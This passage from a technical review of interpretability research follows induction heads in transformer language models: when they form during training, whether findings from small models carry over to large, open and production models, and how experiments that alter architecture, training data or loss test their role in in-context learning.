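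The constant can support opposite conclusions about the projection. If a two-layer model gets its 0.4 nats from induction heads and a huge model gains the same amount, the simplest explanation is that the huge model also gets them from induction heads. But if 0.4 nats are harder to gain from a lower starting loss, the huge model may need additional mechanisms. Also, if Nanda's guess is right, the abilities that distinguish large models from small ones would barely affect the token-loss difference, so accounting for that difference would explain little about few-shot learning.

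Some other measurements did change with model size. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In small models with MLPs and five or six layers, more of them form in the second-to-last layer than in the last. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most are in the first half of the network, which leaves many later layers to process their output. These two models also contain a few heads that score well on prefix matching but have negative copying scores, meaning they find the right token and make it less likely. The researchers exclude these heads from their definition of induction heads and don't know what they are for.

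The phase change also seems to affect how fast models of different sizes learn. By Filan's description of the plot, smaller models improve faster before the phase change and larger ones faster after it. (Olsson and colleagues reverse the order in one sentence, but their next sentence fits Filan's description.) Nanda had no explanation for this pattern either.

### Three heads that do more than copy

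The few-shot claim depends on heads that also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in their largest model and describe three, all of which pass the test on random tokens.

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

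The copying score runs from −1 to 1. The paper lists the pattern-matching head in layer 8 in its table but in layer 26 in its text.

When the opening of *Harry Potter* appears a second time, the literal copying head attends back to the first copy and predicts the same words.

The example text for the translation head gives the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, then French, then German. As the model works through a later version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. Its attention jumps around where the word order differs between the languages. On average, the head pushes the model towards the right word, but it doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. This fits its low copying score, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output.

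For the pattern-matching head, the researchers invented a small classification task. Each line contains either a month or a colour, followed by either an animal or a fruit, and then a number for the combination:

- month and animal: 0
- month and fruit: 1
- colour and animal: 2
- colour and fruit: 3

The model reads lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3" and has to predict the number after each colon. Literal induction helps little here, as in the capitals prompt. To find a helpful example, the head has to use the kinds of words that come before the colon. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of kinds, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly over all the lines. At "January bird", for instance, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it.

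Olsson and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the same head would copy random tokens and also do this. The head may follow one general rule, "find something similar and take what followed", with exact copying as a special case, just as repeating an English sentence is a trivial translation from English into English. Or the head may copy literally when it reads the tokens' own embeddings, and work more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added to them. If earlier layers represent an English word and its French equivalent in nearly the same way, a head that looks for matches will match one with the other.

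On AXRP, Nanda offered a guess about why models might learn this kind of matching. A head that stored every useful pair of related words separately would need a number of links that grows with the square of the number of words. If the model instead marks every name as a name, a head can match any name with any other by comparing the marks, and the amount to store grows only in proportion to the number of names. This makes looser matching a natural extension of the small circuit, though it isn't evidence that the heads in the large model work this way.

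Olsson and colleagues treat all three heads only as evidence of plausibility. They chose the examples, tested a small number of tasks, and could not reverse-engineer the heads. They also didn't remove the heads to see whether the model could still translate or classify, which it might well do. The examples do show that a head can pass the narrow copying test and still do more than copy, so the few-shot claim can't be dismissed just because the definition is too narrow.

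### Did anyone predict it?

The projection would be more impressive if someone had used the small models to forecast the result for the large ones. According to the paper's note on contributions, Chris Olah first noticed the bump in a two-layer model, thought of checking which tokens' losses changed most across it, and made the connection to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then led the data collection and analysis. So the finding began in a very small model, but the note has no dates and doesn't record what the researchers expected before they looked at larger ones.

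Elhage and colleagues had already examined large models by December 2021. In a paper that month, they stated that large models form many induction heads, that these heads are built on K-composition with a previous-token head, and that they appear to drive in-context learning in models of all sizes. They promised the details in their next paper. A video by Olsson about the bump was public at the same time, and the post *transformer circuits* discusses the video's comparison of large and small models. These are early announcements of an observed result, not forecasts made before the observation.

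The circuit would have let someone confidently predict that large models contain induction heads, because ordinary text is full of repetition, two heads are enough to exploit it, and large models have hundreds. It also implies that standard one-layer models should lack them. But it doesn't imply that the heads should form suddenly, early, or at the same time as a jump in the token-loss difference. Someone could expect those things only after seeing the bump in small models, by extrapolating the pattern without knowing its cause. The constant 0.4 nats surprised even a co-author.

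Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer the heads in their full-scale models, so the earlier announcement's claim about K-composition in large models still had no published demonstration.

Induction heads may explain an older finding. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's size and its loss) as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think it quite plausible that this is because one-layer models lack induction heads. They offered this explanation after the fact, but the data existed before anyone had described the heads.

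### What else could explain the coincidence

The 34 models are far from being 34 independent tests. One company trained them all, with one run per model, so the results don't show how much the timing would vary if the same model were trained again from a different random start. All the models that used a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so an unusual stretch of data could in principle have set off a change in many models at once. The models trained on books are a good check on this because they went through the phase change in the same way, but they were all small, and the six full-scale models have no such comparison.

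The sparse checkpoints weaken the evidence further. Fifteen checkpoints leave 14 gaps, and if two unrelated jumps each fell in a random gap, they would share a gap 7% of the time. Six matches in six models would be very unlikely if the models were independent, and Olsson and colleagues reasonably dismiss pure chance as an explanation.

A common cause, such as models learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, is harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have far more room for other combinations. The 40-layer model has about 1.25 million pairs in which one head can feed another, compared with 144 in the two-layer model. The two-layer model had little to find besides induction heads, but in a large model many useful combinations could form at the same time and together account for more of the jump than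 the induction heads do, while producing the same curves with the same timing.

Other mechanisms could also have taken over some of the in-context learning by the end of training, because the loss at position 50 keeps falling after the phase change. The loss at position 500 falls by the same amount, so the gap stays at 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger at the time of the phase change than at the end of training.

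They grade the coincidence in time as "medium, correlational" evidence for every size of model, both for the claim that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it. That grade seems generous for the large models, given their checkpoints. It also seems generous for "most", because if the two changes had a shared cause, their timing would not show how much of the improvement came from induction heads.

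Olsson and colleagues base each overall grade on the strongest evidence of any kind. For the claim that induction heads contribute some of the improvement, they grade the evidence as strong and causal in small models, with or without MLPs. In large models they grade it as medium, and partly correlational and partly mechanistic. The mechanistic argument is that heads which copy repeated text must help at least where text repeats. For the claim that induction heads contribute most of the improvement, they grade the evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational in large models. The causal grades depend on experiments that removed heads, which the researchers ran only on the small models.

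## Repeating the observation in other laboratories' models

Anthropic has not released the 34 models, so nobody else can repeat the measurements on them. But the random-token test works on any model whose attention patterns can be recorded, and other researchers soon applied it to open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Olsson and colleagues published the first such search alongside their own paper. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, looked for heads that met their definition in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. Lieberum found "potential induction heads" in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards, and gave one example each from GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B. When the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* is repeated, these two heads attend from almost every token in the second copy to the token that followed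 it in the first copy.

Neel Nanda later scored every attention head in about 40 open models and published the results as heatmaps in *Induction Mosaic*. This check is not fully independent, since Nanda co-authored the 2022 paper and had trained some of the models himself. The scores also measure only attention, so they can't distinguish induction heads from heads that find the right token and then make it less likely. But the heatmaps show all the heads in each model, which is better evidence than a list of the best few.

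Newer model families also have induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) computes prefix-matching scores for every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied the larger OPT-66B. Tutorials for the software library Penzai locate induction heads in Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, but in different places in the two models. Studying the smaller Gemma would therefore have helped someone predict that the larger one has induction heads, but not which heads they are.

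### Why the timing is harder to check

Seeing the heads form requires checkpoints from the first few billion tokens of training, which few developers publish. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, and evenly spaced ones mostly record the later part of training. The open model OLMo 1B trained on about 3 trillion tokens. Saving it every 50 million tokens, as Anthropic did with its small models, would have produced about 61,000 checkpoints. The checkpoints of the OLMo models that Aoyama and colleagues rejected begin at four billion tokens. By that point, Anthropic's small models had finished the phase change and its large ones were probably well into it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes research on how mechanisms develop as language models train as scarce.

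The main exception is Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released for studying training. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, starting before the first training step. The checkpoints are close together at first, but those around the phase change come at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. This is almost the same spacing as in Anthropic's full-scale models, so researchers can't locate the change much more precisely with Pythia.

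Within those limits, the evidence from other laboratories' models agrees with Anthropic's results. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appear in all of them at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of training. The induction scores rise sharply and then level off or decline slightly. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the same time but keeps rising until the end of training, while function vector heads appear much later. Induction heads appear at around the same step in all seven models, which fits a result from Aoyama and colleagues, who could use batch size and context size to predict when the heads form, regardless of model size.

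### Three models with a billion active parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, June 2026) made the most direct comparison across model designs, following Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B through training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains 64 networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token, so the model uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Its attention layers are standard.

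Xu tested whether induction heads form at the same time as attention sinks, heads that put a large share of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, in which a random pair of tokens, A and B, appears once and A returns at the end. Xu divided each head's attention from the second A to B by its average attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if this ratio, called its selectivity, was at least 50, and as a sink if the corresponding ratio was at least 30.

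The study reports ten checkpoints per model but lists only nine, nine and eight for the three models. The last two columns of the following table give the first listed checkpoint at which a model had reached the milestone.

| Model | Training data, according to Xu | Total tokens | First public checkpoint | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
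| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 300 billion | 2 million | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 3,048 billion | 2 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 419 billion |

In the two OLMo models, attention sinks spread to half the heads only after 11 and 21 times as many tokens as induction heads took to form. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads with sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens, whereas in the other two models it rose gradually. In Pythia, the first sinks and the induction heads appear at the same checkpoint, so their order is unclear. These results count against the idea that a model's attention heads all take on their final roles in one early step. They don't contradict Olsson and colleagues, whose claim was about induction heads.

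It is less clear whether induction appears at the same point in training across designs. OLMoE's figure of 20 billion tokens is its first public checkpoint, so the heads could have formed at any point before then. Pythia's figure of 6 billion is also an upper bound, because Xu's main series skips from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens. Xu included step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) in a separate check of how noisy the measure was, and the best head's selectivity was already 125. Induction in Pythia 1B had therefore begun by that step, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt.

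OLMo 1B looks like a real exception, since its third induction head appeared between 10 and 23 billion tokens, well after the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. However, it had only three such heads at the end of training, so a count of three is a poor sign of when induction began. One of Xu's tables has the first of those three heads already passing at 2 billion tokens, while the text puts the start of induction at about 10 billion. (There is a similar conflict for Pythia, between 0.5 and 6 billion.)

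Xu's results therefore support the claim that induction heads form early, within roughly the first 2% of training, in all three models. They don't establish that the number of tokens at which the heads form carries over from one model to another. They also don't show whether data or architecture would explain a difference, because Pythia and OLMo differ in both and there was only one training run of each. Xu didn't measure the token-loss difference, so the study can't test whether the heads form when that difference jumps.

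### The heads change after they form

For Pythia's strongest induction head, Xu also looked for signs that it was specialising before it passed the test. The measure, called the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions in which a head's output varies across the 2,000 sequences. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs, it is

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

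The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along a single direction. For this head, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens of training, while the head still showed no preference for the right token. The head's output therefore became much more varied before it began to do induction. The same happened in all ten of the final induction heads that Xu sampled, though how far in advance varied. Other types of head show this rise too, so it can't be used on its own to forecast induction.

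More surprisingly, the heads that do induction often change during training. Only about a third of the heads that pass either when induction first appears or in the finished model pass at both points. In OLMo 1B, the overlap is low because heads joined later, and none dropped out. In OLMoE, the selectivities of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

Xu then removed some of these heads to see whether they still mattered. Three early induction heads in Pythia had become attention sinks by the end of training. Removing them when they first formed lowered accuracy on the test by 10 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model made no difference. One of OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead started attending to the previous copy of the current token. Removing it from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that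 accuracy was only about 4–5% by then.

Xu's explanation is that finding the previous copy is a step in the induction circuit, as it is in the variant that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2 but not in the circuit from the two-layer models. Another possibility is that the induction heads came to rely on first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of a token, as they did in Redwood's scrubbing experiments. Either way, an experiment on a finished model's induction heads may reveal little about the heads present during the phase change.

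### Induction without attention heads

State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called the state, which they update with each token. Mamba, a well-known state-space model, also has a "short convolution" in each layer, which mixes the vectors of the last four tokens. Since Mamba has no attention heads, it can't have induction heads as defined here, but it could still show the same behaviour, possibly through similar steps.

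Mamba recognises repetition but needs longer contexts than transformers to do so, according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), which found that its states at matching positions in repeated sequences are very similar. This measures whether the model recognises a repetition, not whether it copies what came next. *Jamba* (2024), which introduced a model combining Mamba with attention, reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba scored 48.8 on a test of classifying film reviews, compared with 84.1 for a transformer of the same size. Mamba often gave answers like "Very Good" or "3/10" when only "Positive" and "Negative" were allowed.

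*Towards Universality* (2024) traced how a Mamba model completes [A][B] … [A] by replacing the information on one path at a time with information from an altered text. A short convolution in layer 17 combines A and B and writes the pair into the state, from which the model retrieves B when A appears again. A transformer would use a previous-token head to combine them at the position of B. Mamba combines them one token later, and the paper does not explain the delay. It concludes that both designs implement the same algorithm with different parts.

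Experiments on models trained from scratch support this. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on lists of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. They corrupted the relevant key and then restored the original information at one position at a time, just before the second layer. In transformers, restoring it at the value brought back the right answer, as one would expect if a previous-token head had already copied the key there. In Mamba, this didn't help, because the first layer had usually already done the whole task.

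Mamba can learn the task with one layer because its convolution gives it access to neighbouring tokens, which a first-layer attention head lacks. It failed the task when the convolution covered only the current token, and learned it once the convolution also covered the previous one. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolutions and used a harder task, in which keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba learned a two-layer circuit similar to a transformer's. The circuit a model learns evidently depends on the components it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists transferability beyond transformers as an open problem.

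### Hybrids and other designs

Hybrid models have a few attention layers among many layers that take less compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid in *Jamba* scored 90.9 on the film reviews. *Jamba* reports 12 heads, spread over all three of the model's attention layers, that resemble induction heads. In the paper's example, the head attends from the final colon, where the model has to give its answer, to the labels of the earlier reviews. The paper presents this as anecdotal evidence, and it doesn't come from the random-token test.

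In more recent hybrids, attention is only part of the mechanism. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. They used Granite 4.0 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. To save computation, some layers in these models use linear attention, which compresses the text into a fixed-size state. In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer looks up the answer, but the linear-attention layers just before it largely determine its query. When they replaced the output of those linear-attention layers with the output from a prompt about a different key, the model gave that key's value in 97–99% of cases. In the larger Qwen models, several successive groups of linear-attention layers share this role, each guiding a different attention layer. So even within one family, models of different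 sizes can divide up the same task differently. The mechanism for repeated random text may differ from the one for this retrieval task.

Models also seem to form fewer induction heads when they have another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models of 1.7 billion parameters with an extra component for copying. These models repeated random sequences better than ordinary models did, but only 4 of their heads had an induction score above 0.3, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models. Good copying in a large model is therefore weak evidence that it has many induction heads.

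None of these studies includes a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in many positions over several passes. The usual test would need adapting for such models because they can typically attend to text on both sides of a gap. A head could therefore find the earlier copy by matching the token after the gap instead of the one before it.

### Induction in a production model

The most detailed evidence from a commercial model comes from Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their method splits the residual stream into features, which are directions that researchers can label with a meaning. This lets them split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features,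 much as the score in the two-layer models split into several terms.

Both steps of the small circuit have a recognisable counterpart. One set of heads moves information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where it activates a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copy the name. But the matching is looser than in the two-layer models. The later heads look partly for any name and partly for names of aunts or uncles. Even in the first set of heads, a first name attends to a title that comes before names, rather than simply to the previous position.

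With "Aunt Mary Sue", the researchers saw both literal and loose matching. The second "Mary" matched a feature for "token after Mary", as in the original circuit, and a separate match linked the two names as belonging to an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending, because they needed fewer than half as many heads when they held the remaining attention patterns fixed.

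*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined more of the same model's heads, using ordinary text instead of random tokens, and found induction heads across all layers. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely, for example across languages or between opposites. One head matches words by rhyme but still copies literally. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then copies that line break.

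This is better evidence for looser matching than the three heads that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, because it shows what the heads match on. There is also some support from outside Anthropic. Bau Lab's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy meanings, and finds both in open models. On the same-circuit claim, the work on Claude suggests that the core of the circuit is still present in a production model, along with much that the two-layer models didn't have. But that conclusion is based on only a few prompts and heads.

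### The limits of the public evidence

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call it Anthropic's "lightweight production model". It was not the company's strongest model at the time, and by late 2026 it was several generations behind. Anthropic hasn't disclosed its size, so we can't compare it with that of the 13-billion-parameter model from 2022. Among open models, OPT-66B is one of the largest with published induction scores, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Size alone does not prevent testing for induction heads. *FlexModel* (2023) describes software for examining models that run across several devices, and demonstrates it by scoring every head for induction.

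Researchers have reported induction heads in at least eight families of open models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, OLMo, Llama, InternLM, Gemma and OPT. Evidence that the heads form early comes from just two of these, Pythia and OLMo, and only Pythia has public checkpoints from the first billion tokens of training.

Outsiders can check very little in commercial models. Anthropic has published a demonstration of its HeadVis tool with some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads, but the demonstration doesn't let users enter new text, so nobody outside the company can use it to run the random-token test. Checking the timing would also require checkpoints from the first few billion tokens of training. Only the developers could have those for today's strongest models, if they kept them.

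## Changing the training to see what follows

So far, the evidence that induction heads cause the jump in the token-loss difference is mostly that the two happen at the same time. A common cause, such as models learning to combine heads in general, could also explain this. A better test is to change something that should affect induction heads and see whether the jump changes too. Researchers have done this by altering the architecture, the training text and the loss.

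### Giving a one-layer model the missing information

A standard one-layer model can't form induction heads because the key at each position contains nothing about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues supplied that information directly, by mixing each key with the previous one:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns in training. The function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key. Olsson and colleagues call this a "smeared key" architecture.

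When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 1, the head works like any other, and when it is close to 0, each position effectively has the previous token's key. In *oak fig seven rope … fig*, the query from the final *fig* then matches the key at *seven* without a previous-token head. At 0.5, a head that matches tokens with themselves would attend equally to the earlier *fig* and to *seven*, so a good induction head has to learn a low value.

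Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models should now go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If the heads are only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer models with smeared keys did show the improvement, and it came earlier in the two-layer models. (The paper's main text says "two-layer and larger", but its section on model details lists only one- and two-layer models with smeared keys.)

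Mixing neighbouring keys tested the clearest risky prediction in the 2022 paper. The circuit found in two-layer models implies that one-layer models lack one specific piece of information. If one-layer models instead did badly because they were too shallow or couldn't combine heads, mixing the keys should have changed little. The result also counts against the common-cause explanation in small models, since a one-layer model has no earlier heads to combine with later ones. Mamba was later found to learn a similar task in one layer, provided its convolution reaches the previous token, which fits the same account.

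One reason for caution is that the paper presents the predictions together with the results, so readers can't tell which came first. The prediction for deeper models was also much harder to get wrong, because it was only that the change might come earlier. Smeared keys also let a head do more than induction, such as attending to *York* only where it follows *New*, and some of the improvement could come from this more precise matching.

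The experiment shows that small models get the improvement once they can easily do induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore describe induction heads as the "minimal mechanism" for it, which leaves open how much other mechanisms contribute in larger models. The researchers didn't train any large models with smeared keys, and they rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. So the risky prediction was about other small models and did not test the projection to large ones.

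### Which texts build the heads

Some texts reward induction far more than others. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training samples that do most to build an induction head, using four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They gave each sample $z$ an influence score:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

$L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token when random text repeats. The gradients $\nabla_\theta$ are taken only with respect to that head's parameters $\theta$. $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current parameters, and its inverse converts a gradient into an estimate of how far training would move them. A sample scores high if learning to predict it would also make the head better at copying.

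The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition, and included XML, LaTeX, program code, database entries and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues retrained the models while either ignoring or duplicating the highest-scoring samples, up to about 10% of the total. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had little effect. A stricter control, which matched the repeated pairs and triples of tokens in the high-scoring samples, also had less effect, so counting short repeats isn't enough to identify the texts that matter.

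No particular set of texts is essential, though. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or duplicated the influential samples. These samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from earlier or later in training worked just as well. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples while the head was forming, its score still rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads form once a model has seen enough repetition, so an unusual stretch of data is unlikely to set off the phase change.

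They saved checkpoints much more often than the public Pythia releases do, so they could also time the change more precisely. The windows they chose for the strongest heads end when the head's score reaches roughly 0.4–0.5, which happened after about 4.2 billion tokens in the 14-million-parameter model and 1.7 billion in the 160-million-parameter one. The timing can therefore differ by more than a factor of two even within one family trained on the same data. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges also depends on context length, growing with its square in a simplified transformer.

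In one experiment, text derived from a small model's samples also strengthened induction heads in larger models. Chen and colleagues took 2,000 influential samples from the 14-million-parameter model, had a language model extract their patterns, and generated new text from those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10–16%. In the largest, which is 11 times the size of the 14-million-parameter model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558. Text based on the largest model's own influential samples raised it only to 0.521.

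The paper calls these patterns "scale-invariant", which is too strong a claim for models of at most 160 million parameters. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers ranked the training samples but did no retraining. The top-ranked samples tended to contain more abstract repetition, such as a table that counts down through the months. The heads' response to the changed data also varied with model size. In the smallest Pythia model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1. In the largest, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as if those heads had taken over its function.

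Chen and colleagues also found that models with stronger induction heads made better use of context, and they describe this as direct causal evidence that the heads drive in-context learning. But they changed the training text, which could improve the use of context in ways that don't involve the heads, and they acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. They measured the use of context with a variant of the token-loss difference, comparing the loss at token 500 with the average loss over the first 50 tokens. The result therefore supports the claim about loss but has little bearing on few-shot learning.

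Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, approached the same problem from the other end, by choosing a change in a model's internal structure and calculating which change in the data should produce it. Their language model had only 3 million parameters. For each head and each token in its context, they estimated a "susceptibility", meaning how much the head would respond if that token counted slightly more in training. If $\chi$ is the matrix of these numbers, a small change $dh$ in the data changes the structure by

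$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

and the smallest data change that comes closest to producing a desired $d\mu$ is $dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$, where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix.

Earlier work on this model had found that the second-strongest pattern in the matrix links induction heads with the tokens that induction helps to predict. The researchers could therefore target the heads just by changing how much those tokens counted. More weight made the circuit form sooner, and less weight delayed or prevented it. The calculation assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as an idealised statistical model of learning, an assumption Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis. Still, the researchers used a trained model's internals to correctly identify the data that would speed up or block a circuit in a new training run.

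### Adding induction without improving few-shot learning

If induction heads produce most few-shot learning, training that strengthens them might improve few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Some were trained only on natural text. Others were also trained on snippets of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size had the same compute, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

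The snippets made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2, and the best model trained with snippets averaged 24.3. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the two kinds of model performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

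Sabry and Belz also removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores and measured the relative drop in accuracy on the simpler tasks. The table compares models trained only on natural text with models also trained on the snippets. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Perplexity: natural only | Perplexity: with snippets | Accuracy lost without induction heads: natural only | Accuracy lost without induction heads: with snippets |
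|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The natural-text models depended more on their induction heads at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model rely on it, perhaps because the snippets create several heads that can replace each other. The percentages are noisy, since removing the same number of random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%.

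The study is weaker evidence against the few-shot claim than its title suggests. According to its abstract, the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but the detailed results show the reverse at 1 billion parameters. Of the heads the researchers selected at that size, 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model and 6 in the model trained with snippets. So at the one size where few-shot accuracy clearly differed, the more accurate model also had more of these heads. At the smaller sizes, the snippets increased the number of such heads only from 3 to 5 and from 7 to 8, which may be too little to affect accuracy. Replacing natural text with snippets could also have cancelled out a small gain.

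A third group of models was trained on snippets whose second half was in reverse order, but hardly any of their heads learned to copy backwards. The circuit may be part of the reason. To continue a reversed string, a head has to find the token that came just *before* the earlier copy. In these models, information only flows forwards through the text, so the key at that token can't include what came after it. A previous-token head therefore can't help, and the model would need a different circuit.

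### Training a model not to copy

The most direct test of the few-shot claim goes the other way and suppresses induction. Şahin and colleagues did this with a method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained two models of 1 billion parameters with the Pythia design, one in the ordinary way and one with part of the loss removed. The HAPAX model got no credit for predicting the token at position $j$ if the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the context, that is, if for some earlier $i$

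$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)$$

If *fig seven* has already appeared, a later *seven* after *fig* doesn't count towards the loss, while *rope* after *fig* does. The model still reads every token. The rule excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%.

This removes the reward for copying, and it also lets a HAPAX model lower its loss by learning *not* to repeat earlier pairs. Among the tokens that still count, whatever followed the current token earlier is never the right answer, because the rule excludes the cases where it would be.

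The HAPAX model largely learned this. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random strings of 25 tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them suddenly. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and it took 1,800 steps. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely. The model also did badly at tasks where the answer is in the prompt. Its accuracy at picking the first of three words was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

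Şahin and colleagues then tested whether the model could still do few-shot tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital. They used 34 of these abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Some of the tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. To control for this, they ran each task a second time with the right answer kept out of the examples.

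| Type of task (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering longer texts (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
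| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The two models did about equally well on the standard test, but the HAPAX model did better when the answers were kept out.

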